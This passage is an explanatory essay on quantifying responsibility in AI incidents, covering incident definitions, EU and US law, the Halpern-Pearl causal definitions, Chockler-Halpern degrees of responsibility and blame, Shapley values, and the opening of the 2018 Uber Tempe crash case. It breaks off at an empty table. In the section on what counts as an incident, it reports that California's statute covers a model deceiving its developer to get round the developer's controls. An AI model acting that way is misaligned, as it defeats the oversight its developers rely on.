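# Measuring degrees of responsibility in real AI incidents

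## AI incidents, the parties to them and the kinds of responsibility

When an AI system contributes to harm, courts, regulators, insurers and engineers have to decide who is responsible, and how much. This is hard because many parties shape what an AI system does. One company trains the underlying model, another builds a product on it, a third installs the product, and a user decides whether to act on its output. Researchers in causal reasoning, a field that philosophy and computer science share, have tried to quantify degrees of responsibility. Their measures start from a description of what depended on what, and give each party's act a number between 0 and 1. Only tests on real incidents can show whether such numbers can divide blame among developers, deployers, users and perhaps the AI system itself.

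The law leaves much unsettled about who is responsible when AI causes harm. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that recent incidents with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, have intensified the dispute over who should be held responsible for harm, including harm during testing. The European Union has withdrawn its proposed directive on AI liability. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees gaps in liability for agents, especially in the liability of model developers.

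### What counts as an incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system is implicated in harm or near harm. This wording follows the AI Incident Database, a public archive of such events. Its editors apply a but-for test, described in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). Under this test, a system is implicated unless the specific harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without it. The system need not be the only or main cause.

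The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) proposes nearly the same test. A malfunction is causal if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it. A malfunction that makes a patient die tonight instead of next year, of the same illness, therefore counts as a cause. Indirect causes count too, such as a faulty analysis of a scan that leads a physician to the wrong diagnosis. But the draft excludes incidents due to unexpected user errors, so its test is not purely causal. If the harm required both a system's fault and a user's error, both caused it, even if the error was unexpected. The exclusion rests on a view about who should be held responsible, and the draft applies it when deciding whether there was an incident at all.

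Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether to include near harm. The database's editors count a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power as a near-harm event, but usually not a robot that detects its own fault and shuts down, because the safeguard worked. The OECD reserves "incident" for actual harm and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard". *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) bases its reporting form on that distinction. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these definitions with the statutes. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" requires actual harm. California's definition of a "critical safety incident", which New York has adopted, also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, if this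 materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even when nobody is hurt. A measure of responsibility can use the wider definition, but when there is no injury to explain, the modeller has to choose another outcome, such as "the worker was in danger", and that choice can change the result.

### Developer, deployer, user

The developer builds the AI system, the deployer puts it into service, and the user operates it or converses with it. One firm can hold several of these roles.

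In a hypothetical case, a chain of clinics licenses a language model from a model company, uses it to build a triage assistant, and installs the assistant in its clinics under its own brand. Nurses type in symptoms and get an urgency rating. The assistant rates a man with chest pain as low risk, the nurse sends him home, and he dies of a heart attack that night. The model company is a developer. The chain is also a developer, because it built the assistant, and it is the deployer. The nurse is the user and an employee of the chain.

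The EU AI Act defines the parties differently from the AI Incident Database. Under *Article 3* of the Act, a company that has a system developed and markets it under its own name is a "provider", even if it built nothing itself. A "deployer" is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes, so a person chatting with a bot at home is not one. In the database, a deployer can be anyone who intentionally used the system, including an attacker.

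Any division of blame depends on who is listed as a party. The clinic case shows this, using equal shares only as an illustration. If each of the four roles (model developer, assistant developer, deployer and user) gets one share, the chain carries three quarters of the blame, because it holds two of the roles and also answers for its nurse, the user. If each of the two companies gets one share, the chain carries half the blame for the same incident.

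### Four kinds of responsibility

In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) break down the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The actor may be a person, an institution or an AI system. The occurrence may be an output of the system, a human decision or omission, or a consequence such as a death. People can avoid much confusion by saying which occurrence they mean. The nurse, for example, may be responsible for the discharge but not at all for the rating. Porter and colleagues also distinguish four senses of "is responsible for", which they adapt from a scheme by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

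Causal responsibility means being a cause of the occurrence, though not necessarily the biggest one. One suggested test is whether the act was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. In the clinic, the low rating, the nurse's decision to trust it and the chain's decision to install the assistant all pass this test.

Role responsibilities are the tasks, moral duties and legal duties that come with a position. The chain ought to test the assistant before relying on it, and the nurse ought to question a rating that looks wrong. Porter and colleagues add that a role has to be achievable. If the chain allows ninety seconds per patient, for example, the nurse mostly can't fulfil the duty to double-check every rating.

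Legal responsibility is liability to be punished or to pay compensation. The most common route to compensation in English-speaking legal systems is a negligence claim, in which the claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused harm of a kind the duty covers. In other claims, the claimant has to prove less. A manufacturer can be strictly liable for a defective product, without proof of carelessness, and an employer is generally liable for wrongs its employees commit at work.

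Moral responsibility has two grades, attributability and accountability. An act is attributable to a person who caused the outcome, could have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen it. That person is accountable, meaning that others can fittingly resent them or demand an apology, only if they also failed in a moral duty or in the care that people owe one another.

On this account, causation is necessary for both liability and moral responsibility but sufficient for neither. (Employers' liability is hard to reconcile with the claim that causation is necessary, since the employer pays for what somebody else caused.) Suppose the dead man's wife drove him to the clinic when a hospital would have saved him. Her choice of destination was a cause of his death in the same sense as the nurse's decision, but she breached no duty and could not have known what would result. A score computed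 from causation alone might be about as high for her as for the nurse, so a measure meant to track blame also needs inputs on what each party owed and what it could foresee.

Unlike the other actors, the AI system can be a cause and have a task but, according to Porter and colleagues, cannot bear legal or moral responsibility. They argue that no legal system treats AI systems as persons, and that AI systems are not moral agents because they cannot choose not to act as they do. The second argument is open to dispute, since some philosophers would say the same of people. Lima and Cha (2020), in *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders*, agreed that AI is not a moral agent but expected the public to blame it anyway because it is visibly connected to the harm. They wanted society to consider holding the system responsible alongside its makers and users, which would mean giving it assets or insurance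 from which to pay. The clinic's assistant has no legal personhood and no such arrangement, so if a measure assigns it a third of the responsibility, somebody has to decide who answers for that third.

### One death and a general tendency

"The assistant caused this man's death" is a claim about a single event, while "assistants of this kind cause deaths" is a claim about a tendency. Either can be true without the other. If nurses working alone miss five heart attacks in every hundred and nurses with the assistant miss two, the assistant saves lives in general. Even so, the nurse may have been about to call an ambulance on this particular evening and decided against it because of the rating. An assistant with a very poor record may also have had nothing to do with a given death, because the nurse never looked at the screen.

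Incident records describe single events. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) calls the database's definition of an incident "eventy" because it covers only risks that have come true. Hazards that have not yet hurt anyone are recorded separately as "issues". Measures of responsibility also assess one event at a time, but they still need general evidence. Nobody can rerun the evening without the assistant, so a claim about what would have happened relies on how nurses usually behave. The record of past misses is also evidence of what the chain and the model company should have expected.

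Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether one failure that recurs across many deployments is one incident or many. If the assistant misses forty heart attacks in forty clinics, each case raises a separate causal question and involves a different nurse, but the same decision by the model company figures in all of them. The company's share of responsibility could differ from case to case.

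### What courts, investigators and databases do

Courts, safety investigators and incident databases use the idea of responsibility for different purposes. A court decides whether a particular defendant must pay or be punished, so it looks for duties and breaches as well as causes, and it may have to assign each party a percentage of responsibility. It can also refuse to shift responsibility to users. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, June 2026) describes a German ruling that held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. Safety investigators want to prevent the next accident, and many of them avoid assigning fault. Porter and colleagues report that NHS England advises its patient-safety investigators not to use the word "cause", because people associate it with blame. The editors of the AI Incident Database name an alleged developer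 and an alleged deployer for each event and do not adjudicate between them. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), an analysis of 962 incidents in that database, found that having identifiable responsible parties does not necessarily lead to more accountability.

### Four tests for a measure of responsibility

A mathematically sound measure of responsibility can still be useless after a real incident. Its usefulness depends on the answers to four questions.

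1. Does the record supply the inputs? For the clinic, a modeller would want the text the nurse typed, the version of the model that was running, the chain's test results and the name of whoever approved the launch. Sidhu and colleagues ask organisations to keep records of this sort, and warn that deployers may be unable to monitor some of it. The organisation that has to explain a decision often does not hold the evidence, as Piernot and Jankov (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, point out. Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which the European Commission's draft guidance quotes on this point, forbids a provider to alter a system in ways that could spoil a later inquiry into causes before it has told the authorities. According to the Latvian central bank's page *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, however, the reporting duty behind that rule starts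 only in December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others. And even perfect logs contain only what happened. Whether the nurse would have called an ambulance without the rating is not in any log.

2. Do reasonable modellers get the same answer? Every causal model leaves things out, and Porter and colleagues say openly that they dropped variables from theirs to keep it clear. One modeller stops at the nurse's decision. Another adds the ninety-second appointments, and the chain's part grows. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives a reason to expect this: the errors closest to an incident arise from earlier choices about design and from the surroundings in which the agent works, so much depends on how far back the modeller goes. The OECD's form has the same looseness. A reporter could fairly enter the clinic death under "direct cause", which points at the system, or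 under "overreliance", which points at the nurse, or tick both. Sidhu and colleagues think a variety of classifications can be useful, since each answers a different question. A share of blame is less forgiving. If two careful people give the chain 0.3 and 0.8, the number will not settle anything between the chain and the model company.

3. Does the measure tell the parties apart? Suppose the man would have lived had the model company fixed a known flaw, or had the chain delayed the launch, or had the nurse ignored the rating. A measure that gives all three the top score has answered "who" and left "how much" where it was. Equal scores are sometimes correct, of course. They count against a measure when one party knew of the flaw and said nothing, another had no way of knowing, and the scores are still the same.

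4. Does the answer agree with informed judgement, and if not, which is at fault? Investigators, judges, engineers and jurors who have studied an incident are the best available check, but they are not infallible. Porter and colleagues describe two ways in which judgement goes wrong. The nearest human operator can become a "liability sink", often because that person is the easiest to sue, or a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame for a wider failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash. If a jury put nearly everything on the nurse and a measure did not, the measure might well be right. So a disagreement has to be traced to its source. Where the jurors relied on something the model lacks, such as a warning that the chain ignored, the model needs repair. Where they relied on who happened to be standing closest, the fault is theirs. There is also the possibility that the two were never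 answering the same question: a jury that assigns fault and a formula that counts causal dependence can differ without either having made a mistake.

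## How a degree of responsibility is calculated

Researchers in causal reasoning record what depended on what in a causal model, a set of variables with an equation for how each depends on the others. Most of their measures of responsibility derive from a definition of "cause" that the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published in 2001 and revised in 2005. Halpern revised it again in 2015.

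### A small causal model

The clinic death needs only four variables, each with the value 1 or 0. F is 1 if the model company shipped a language model with a flaw that makes it underrate chest pain. L is 1 if the chain launched the assistant without testing for the flaw. T is 1 if the nurse trusted the rating, and D is 1 if the man died. Suppose he would have lived had any one of the first three been otherwise. The equation for his death is then

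D = min(F, L, T)

so D is 1 only if F, L and T are all 1, as they were that evening.

Everything else that mattered, such as the man's blocked artery, belongs to the background, which the modeller takes as given, so nothing in it can come out as a cause. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives the example of a model with no variable for smoking, which can never show that smoking caused somebody's lung cancer.

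To run the but-for test, the modeller changes one variable and recalculates the outcome, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Setting T to 0 gives D = 0, so the nurse's trust was a but-for cause of the death. Setting F or L to 0 also gives D = 0, so the test identifies three causes, but it cannot rank them.

The equations work in only one direction, and Halpern compares the equals sign to an assignment in a computer program, where the right-hand side determines the left, but not the reverse. Changing an effect therefore doesn't change its causes. For example, if a surgeon had saved the man at the last minute, the language model would still have been faulty.

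### Where the but-for test fails

The but-for test gives the wrong answer under overdetermination, when two causes are present and each is enough alone. Suppose the clinic also used a paper checklist that put the man at low risk, and the nurse would have sent him home on either result. With R for the assistant's low rating and C for the checklist's, the equation becomes D = max(R, C). If only one of the ratings had been low, the nurse would still have sent him home and he would still have died. By the but-for test, neither rating was a cause of his death, although nothing else led the nurse to send him home.

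The but-for test also fails in cases of pre-emption. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Because the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, her throw does not count as a cause under the test. The clinic case would have the same structure if a tired doctor had been ready to send the man home in case the nurse did not.

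### The Halpern-Pearl definition

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) sets out all three versions of the definition. Each has three conditions, labelled AC1, AC2 and AC3, and the versions differ only in AC2.

AC1 requires that the candidate cause and the outcome both happened. AC3 requires that the cause contain nothing superfluous. Without AC3, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, the combination of dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

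AC2 is the main condition, and in the 2001 version it has two parts. Part (a) is a but-for test under a contingency. The modeller may first set some other variables to values they did not have, and then checks whether changing the candidate cause prevents the outcome. With Billy's throw removed, the bottle breaks if Suzy throws but not otherwise, so her throw passes part (a).

Billy's throw also satisfies part (a), but part (b) rules it out. Part (b) requires that, under the contingency, the outcome still occur when the candidate cause keeps its actual value, even if the modeller resets any of the steps between cause and outcome to their actual values. Billy's rock never hit an intact bottle, so the actual value of "Billy's rock hits" is "no". If Suzy does not throw and the modeller resets that step to "no", the bottle stays whole even though Billy throws, so his throw fails part (b) and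 is not a cause.

This works only if the model has separate variables for each rock hitting the bottle. A model with just the two throws and the bottle does not distinguish Suzy's role from Billy's. More generally, Halpern argues that anyone who claims one potential cause pre-empted another must point to something that would have differed if the other had caused the outcome, such as the side from which a bullet entered the body. In the clinic, that could be a log entry showing who signed the discharge.

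The 2005 version tightened part (b) because of a counterexample in which one man loads a second man's gun, the second man does not shoot, and a third man shoots a prisoner dead with his own gun. Loading the unused gun was a cause of death under the 2001 version but not under the 2005 version, which requires that the outcome still occur even if the modeller makes only some of the changes in the contingency.

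The 2015 modification is simpler because it lets the modeller hold other variables only at the values they actually had. Suzy's throw is a cause because, with "Billy's rock hits" held at its actual value, "no", the bottle would have stayed whole if she had not thrown. Part (b) becomes unnecessary, since holding variables at their actual values cannot change the actual outcome.

Under all three versions, a but-for cause is a cause. They differ on overdetermination. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, the assistant's rating and the checklist were each a cause of the man's death. Under the 2015 version, the two together were a cause, and each alone was only "part of a cause". The 2015 version also treats safeguards that had no threat to stop differently. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote into a cup of coffee that an assassin planned to poison but did not. Under the older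 versions, the antidote is a cause of the drinker's survival because it would have mattered if the coffee had been poisoned. Under the 2015 version, it is at most part of a cause, together with the assassin's change of mind.

Halpern admits he knows no way to prove that a definition is the right one, and claims only to show that it is useful. The choice of variables matters at least as much as the choice of version. Suppose lightning and an arsonist's match both strike a dry forest, and either alone would have burned it down. In a simple model, both have the same causal status. If the modeller adds the variable "the match started the fire without lightning", then under all three versions the lightning is a cause and the match is not even part of one. Halpern defends this result because the extra variable reflects what the modeller cares about. The result is harder to accept in a dispute over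 blame, since an expert hired by the arsonist could add the variable just to get it.

### From cause to degree

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned the yes-or-no definition into a number. If a party's act was not a cause of the outcome, its degree of responsibility is 0. If it was, the degree is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the party's act.

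The main example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner takes it 11–0, five other voters would have to switch, making the result 6–5, before one remaining supporter's vote became decisive. So k is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the result was 6–5, each of the six supporters could have changed it alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. The five who voted for the loser have a degree of 0. The degrees add up to 11/6 in the landslide and 6 in the close election, so they are not shares of a fixed total.

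In cases of pre-emption, the degree depends on which contingencies the modeller allows. If the modeller holds "Billy's rock hits" at its actual value, "no", Suzy's throw is decisive without any change to the facts, so her degree is 1. But this requires imagining that Billy throws accurately and still misses, and Chockler and Halpern allow the modeller to rule out such an odd contingency. Suzy's throw is then decisive only if Billy doesn't throw, which is one change to the facts, so her degree falls to 1/2.

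*From Checking to Inference* (Ibrahim and Pretschner, 2020) uses a later form of the measure with the 2015 definition. This form divides 1 by the sum of the number of variables in the cause and the smallest number of variables that the modeller has to hold fixed. Each voter in the landslide still gets 1/6, because any six of the eleven voters together form a cause. Suzy gets 1/2, because the cause has one variable and the modeller has to hold one other fixed.

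Halpern calls the basic formula "naive" and offers variants. The degree could fall faster, as 1/2^k, or the modeller could give some variables more weight than others. Another variant counts how many of the possible changes would make a party decisive. Suppose one voter controls a block of eight votes, another controls three, and both back the winner. If the larger voter may split the block, the smaller voter has a degree of 1/2 under the basic formula, and would still have 1/2 with a single vote alongside a block of a thousand. Under the counting variant, the smaller voter's degree is 3/8, because the larger voter could switch anywhere from one to eight votes, and three of those eight changes would make the smaller voter decisive.

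### Two polluters

Halpern's pollution example shows how far such measures can diverge. Firm A dumps 100 kg of a pollutant into a river, firm B dumps 60 kg, and the fish die. Who is responsible depends on how much pollutant kills the fish, and Halpern considers thresholds of 120 kg, 80 kg and 50 kg.

Suppose first that each firm dumps either its whole load or nothing. If it takes 120 kg to kill the fish, neither load is enough alone, and the fish would have lived if either firm had dumped nothing. Both firms therefore have a degree of 1. If it takes 80 kg, A's load is enough alone but B's is not. A is a but-for cause and has a degree of 1. B's load makes no difference whether A dumps or not, so B has a degree of 0. If it takes 50 kg, either load is enough alone. Each firm's load makes a difference only if the other firm's load is removed, which is one change, so each firm has a degree of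 1/2.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides a total among the parties. The parties join one at a time, and each gets credit for what it adds. A party's share is the average of what it adds over all possible orders. In symbols, if v(S) is the harm that a group S produces without the others, party i receives the average of v(S and i together) − v(S), where S is whoever joined before i. With two firms, there are only two orders. At 120 kg, the firm that joins second kills the fish, and each firm is second in one order, so each gets 1/2. At 80 kg, A kills the fish whether it joins first or second, so it gets the full share. At 50 kg, whichever firm joins first kills the fish, so each gets 1/2 again.

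Dividing by weight ignores the threshold altogether. A dumped 100 of the 160 kg, or 62.5%, and B dumped 37.5%.

The table gives these results as an illustration. It also adds a column, calculated with the 2001 definition, for a model in which each firm could have dumped any amount up to its actual load. Each cell gives A's figure first.

| Fish die at | Degree, all or nothing | Degree, any amount | Shapley value | Share by weight |
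|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 62.5% and 37.5% |
| 80 kg | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1/2 | 1 and 0 | 62.5% and 37.5% |
| 50 kg | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 62.5% and 37.5% |

At 80 kg, B's degree rises from 0 to 1/2 only because the modeller allows A to dump less than a full load; the river and the firms' conduct are unchanged. If A had dumped 30 kg, for example, B's 60 kg would have determined the outcome. Under the 2015 definition, B's degree stays at 0 in both models because the modeller may not invent a smaller load for A.

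Shares calculated with the Shapley value always add up to the whole harm, which makes the method attractive for dividing damages. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* applies it to negligence, averaging how much each injurer adds to the victim's loss across the scenarios in which one or more of them are careless. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, apply it to road accidents. They used the US road safety regulator's files to rebuild three accidents in a driving simulator. At each moment before the crash, their method lets some of the vehicles take the safest available action while the others do what they really did, and computes the probability that a crash still happens. It then uses the Shapley value to divide responsibility among the vehicles. Niu and colleagues call the result a "degree of responsibility", but it is a different quantity from Chockler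 and Halpern's.

Because the two firms' Shapley values must add up to 1, each firm gets 1/2 whether the harm needed both firms or either would have been enough. Each firm's degree of responsibility, by contrast, is 1 if the harm needed both and 1/2 if either would have been enough.

### What happens when safeguards fail

That distinction matters for AI incidents because harm often occurs only when several safeguards fail. In Halpern's two-cause case, each cause has a degree of responsibility of 1 if the outcome requires both, and 1/2 if either is enough. The same reasoning applies to any number of causes.

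Suppose n safeguards failed, none of the failures caused another, and the harm could occur only if all of them failed. Restoring any one safeguard would have prevented the harm without any other change, so k is 0 and each failure has a degree of responsibility of 1, regardless of n.

Now suppose that any one of the n failures would have been enough to cause the incident. Restoring one safeguard would not have prevented the incident while the other n − 1 failures remained. Those failures have to be fixed first, so k is n − 1 and each failure has a degree of 1/n. With two failures, each has a degree of 1/2, and with ten, each has 1/10.

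Between these extremes, the harm may occur only if at least q of the n failures do. The modeller then has to undo n − q of the other failures before one failure becomes decisive, so its degree of responsibility is 1/(n − q + 1). In the landslide election, n = 11 and q = 6, which gives a degree of 1/6. With five failures, the degree is 1 if the harm required all five, 1/3 if it required three and 1/5 if it required only one, whereas the Shapley value is 1/5 in all three cases.

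The clinic death would not have happened without the flaw, the untested launch and the trusting nurse, so each of the three has a degree of 1. If the chain had also employed a second nurse to check discharges, and that nurse had been asleep, all four would have a degree of 1. No party can lower its degree by pointing to someone else's failure. But the measure also doesn't distinguish between the parties in incidents like this, which are typical under layered protection.

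In the same design, a component's degree of responsibility for success can differ from its degree for failure. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the degree to measure fault tolerance. If a component has a degree of 1 for the system's success, its failure brings the system down, while a degree of 1/3 means that the system can survive two failures at once. If three independent safeguards all work and any one would have been enough, each has a degree of 1/3 for keeping the patient safe, but if all three fail, each failure has a degree of 1 for the harm.

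The result changes when one failure causes another. Suppose a developer's flaw also switches off the deployer's monitoring, and either failure alone would have caused the harm. Without the flaw, neither failure occurs, so the flaw's degree of responsibility is 1. The missing monitoring has a degree of 1/2 under the 2001 definition and 0 under the 2015 one.

A degree of responsibility does not directly determine how much someone owes. Chockler and Halpern imagine that the bottle was worth $100 and that both rocks hit it at the same instant, when either would have been enough to break it. Suzy and Billy then each have a degree of 1/2, but under American tort law they often would not simply owe $50 each. Under joint and several liability, the owner can collect the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money. If it had taken both rocks to break the bottle, each child would have a degree of 1, and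 the owner would receive $200 if both were charged in full.

### From responsibility to blame

A degree of responsibility takes the facts as they were, whether or not the party could have known them. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame as well. It starts from the situations that the party considered possible before acting, with a probability for each. The modeller computes the party's degree of responsibility in every situation, multiplies it by that situation's probability and adds up the results:

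degree of blame = sum of (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it)

In a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen, one rifle holds a live bullet, the other nine hold blanks, and nobody knows which is which. All ten fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. Before firing, though, each had one chance in ten of holding the live bullet, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A marksman who wrongly felt certain of holding the live bullet would have a degree of blame of 1 but a degree of responsibility of 0.

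The degree of blame depends on which beliefs are put into the formula, and the formula doesn't specify which to use. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a drug to a patient with high blood pressure, not knowing that the drug is dangerous for people with that condition. The patient dies. The degree of blame is 0 if the calculation uses what the doctor actually believed. A lawyer would answer that the danger was well documented and that the doctor should have measured the patient's blood pressure. If the calculation uses what the doctor would have believed after doing so, the degree of blame is high.

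For a company that never tested its product, the degree of blame depends largely on whether it is calculated from the beliefs the company had or the beliefs it ought to have had. Suppose the clinic chain thought there was a 1% chance that the assistant would miss a case like this one, but a proper test would have raised that estimate to 40%. If the launch has a degree of responsibility of 1 when the assistant misses the case and 0 otherwise, the chain's degree of blame is 0.01 based on its own beliefs and 0.4 based on the beliefs it ought to have had. To use the 0.4 figure, someone has to establish that the chain had a duty to test.

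The same arithmetic can turn general statistics into a figure for a single event. In another example that Chockler and Halpern discuss, a farmer sprays insecticide, which raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. The neighbour catches one, at a cost of $300. Of every thirty people who catch a cold under these conditions, twenty would have caught it anyway and ten would not. The probability that the spraying was a cause is therefore 1/3, so the farmer's degree of blame is 1/3 and the farmer's share of the cost is $100. This calculation uses beliefs from after the event. It estimates how likely the farmer is to have caused the cold, but does not address whether the farmer could have foreseen it.

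Chockler and Halpern do not offer either measure as a full account of moral responsibility. Both measures leave out the party's intentions, except where its beliefs reveal them, and the other actions it could have taken. Later measures of blameworthiness add how much the party would have had to give up to avoid the harm.

### Omissions and what is normal

Many failures in AI incidents are omissions, such as a test that nobody ran. A causal model can treat an omission as a cause, but it is then hard to limit which omissions count. Halpern imagines a hospital with a hundred doctors. The one assigned to treat Billy forgets, but Billy would have recovered if any of the hundred had treated him. In a model with a variable for every doctor, all hundred omissions are causes of his illness, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1.

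The modeler can solve the problem by leaving out the other ninety-nine doctors. Halpern describes a more principled solution, developed with the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, which ranks possible situations by how normal they are. A contingency counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. Doctors normally treat the patients assigned to them, not other doctors' patients, so only Billy's own doctor's failure to treat him remains a cause.

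"Normal" here covers what usually happens, what morality requires and what the law or a convention prescribes. If a seat belt breaks in a crash and was weaker than the legal standard, its weakness can be a cause of the death. If it met the standard, the violence of the crash counts as the cause instead. The ranking therefore brings duties into the causal model. Halpern concedes that a modeller can make any claim of causation false by choosing a suitable ranking. Two experts could agree on every fact about the clinic but disagree about whether the missing test was a cause, because they disagree about whether chains normally test such assistants.

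### How hard the calculation is

To calculate a degree of responsibility, a computer must find the smallest set of changes that makes an act decisive. Each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of possible sets. In a model with only yes-or-no variables, deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer is easy to check but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Chockler and Halpern prove that calculating the degree itself takes only a few more steps of the same kind. A program can find k, the number of changes in the smallest set, by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, so a model with a thousand variables needs about ten such searches. If variables can take more than two values, each search belongs to a harder class of problems. To calculate the degree of blame, the program must calculate responsibility separately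 for every situation that the party considered possible.

These are worst-case results, and performance in practice looks much better. Ibrahim, Rehwald and Pretschner (2019), in *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving*, report that methods based on plain search had handled fewer than 30 variables. They translated the 2015 definition into a type of logic problem that existing software solves very quickly, and checked causes in models of more than 4,000 variables in under five seconds. A year later, Ibrahim and Pretschner checked causes in models of more than 8,000 variables within seconds. Finding a cause without a candidate to check took minutes.

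Models of real accidents are far smaller. Ibrahim and Pretschner mention one of the 2002 mid-air collision over Germany, which has 95 factors. Trying every combination of 95 yes-or-no factors would take about 4 × 10^28 trials, but the newer methods easily handle much larger models. Computing time is therefore unlikely to prevent anyone from scoring an AI incident. Writing the equations is harder, because each one is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, and someone has to defend it. Both methods also require yes-or-no variables and a model without feedback loops, so a long exchange in which a user and a chatbot influence each other would need separate variables for every turn.

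### Whether causation comes in degrees

Some philosophers and lawyers think it is a mistake to calculate degrees of responsibility, because an event either was a cause or was not. Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, accepts that causation is all-or-nothing but argues that causes can contribute to an outcome to different degrees. If Alice and Bob join hands around a tree, it makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded it more than Bob did, but if her arms are longer, she contributed more to surrounding it. Similarly, several events can cause a crash together, with some contributing more than others.

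Kaiserman measures a cause's contribution by how close it came to being enough on its own. The formula divides the probability of the outcome given that cause by the sum of these probabilities for all the causes that acted together, so their contributions add up to 1. For example, a committee of four votes unanimously not to replace old equipment, which later injures a worker. The chair has two votes, the others have one each, and the motion needs three to pass. If each member had a 50% chance of voting in favour, then for the chair and one colleague, whose three votes were enough, the chair's contribution is about 0.58 and the colleague's about 0.42.

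Kaiserman takes it as obvious that the chair contributed more. But Chockler and Halpern's formula gives all four members a degree of 1/2, because one other person's switch is enough to make any of them decisive. The Shapley value gives the chair 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. Kaiserman also concludes that a defendant in a tort case should pay only in proportion to the contribution of their wrongdoing. But that contribution depends on what the speaker takes for granted. A drunk driver's share of a crash shrinks once the design of the tyres and the slope of the road are also counted as causes.

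The philosopher Carolina Sartorio argues in *More of a Cause?* (2019) that causation only appears to come in degrees, and that this illusion can be explained away. The argument concerns liability in war. *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, also by Sartorio, explains that some theorists hold that civilians are not legitimate targets because they contribute so little to an unjust war. One of Sartorio's puzzles compares two killings in which a pair of assassins fire at the same moment. In the first, either bullet alone would have killed the victim, and in the second, it took both. The assassins contributed more in the second killing if degrees track how necessary a cause was, but more in the first if degrees track how nearly sufficient it was. Chockler and Halpern's measure fits the necessity view, since it gives each assassin 1/2 in the first killing and 1 in the second.

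Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, make a more general objection. They count at least seven approaches to measuring degrees of causation and find no reason to prefer any one of them. They also think that blaming people to different extents does not require such degrees. Suppose two people each pour ten litres of poison into a lake, and all of the first person's poison ends up in the water while nearly all of the second's evaporates. The first person is more to blame because they caused more pollution, and this explanation does not require calling them "more of a cause". Similarly, if a careful driver and one who is texting collide, both can be causes in the same full sense even though only the texting driver was careless.

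Their objection fits the polluters well. At 80 kg, firm B gets 0, 1/2 or 37.5% depending on the measure and the model, and no fact about the river determines which figure is its real degree of causation. The objection is weaker against each figure taken alone. Once the model is fixed, there is a definite answer to how many other things would have had to change before B's load mattered. Baron and colleagues deny that this answer, or any rival to it, is *the* degree to which B caused the fish to die.

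Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, reply that degrees can be useful without being unique. They point to experiments in which people rate causes on a scale. Some participants were fully confident that a cause was a weak one, so a middling rating doesn't have to express doubt about whether something was a cause. In a team cooking contest where a single high score was enough to win, people gave less credit to each of three high scorers than to a lone high scorer. Chockler and Halpern's measure of how close a cause is to being decisive predicts such ratings well.

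That is evidence about how people judge causes, and it gives some support to the idea that the formula matches common sense. It does not show that the numbers measure shares of blame. Illari and colleagues agree with their opponents that degrees of causality cannot determine degrees of moral responsibility.

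## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe as a causal model

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was probably the first pedestrian to die in a crash with an autonomous vehicle. The crash is a good test case for causal measures because the evidence is detailed. The car's computers logged what the sensors detected, a camera filmed the operator, and engineers later simulated what would have happened with other equipment. The main account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame.

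Uber was both the developer and the deployer. Its Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo XC90 with sensors and driving software and was testing it on public roads. The user was an Uber employee in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

### The last six seconds

Herzberg was crossing from the central median, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. Signs on the median prohibited crossing, although a decorative brick path there looked like a walkway. The level of methamphetamine in her blood strongly indicated that she was impaired. Streetlights lit the road, and the car approached at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit.

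| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
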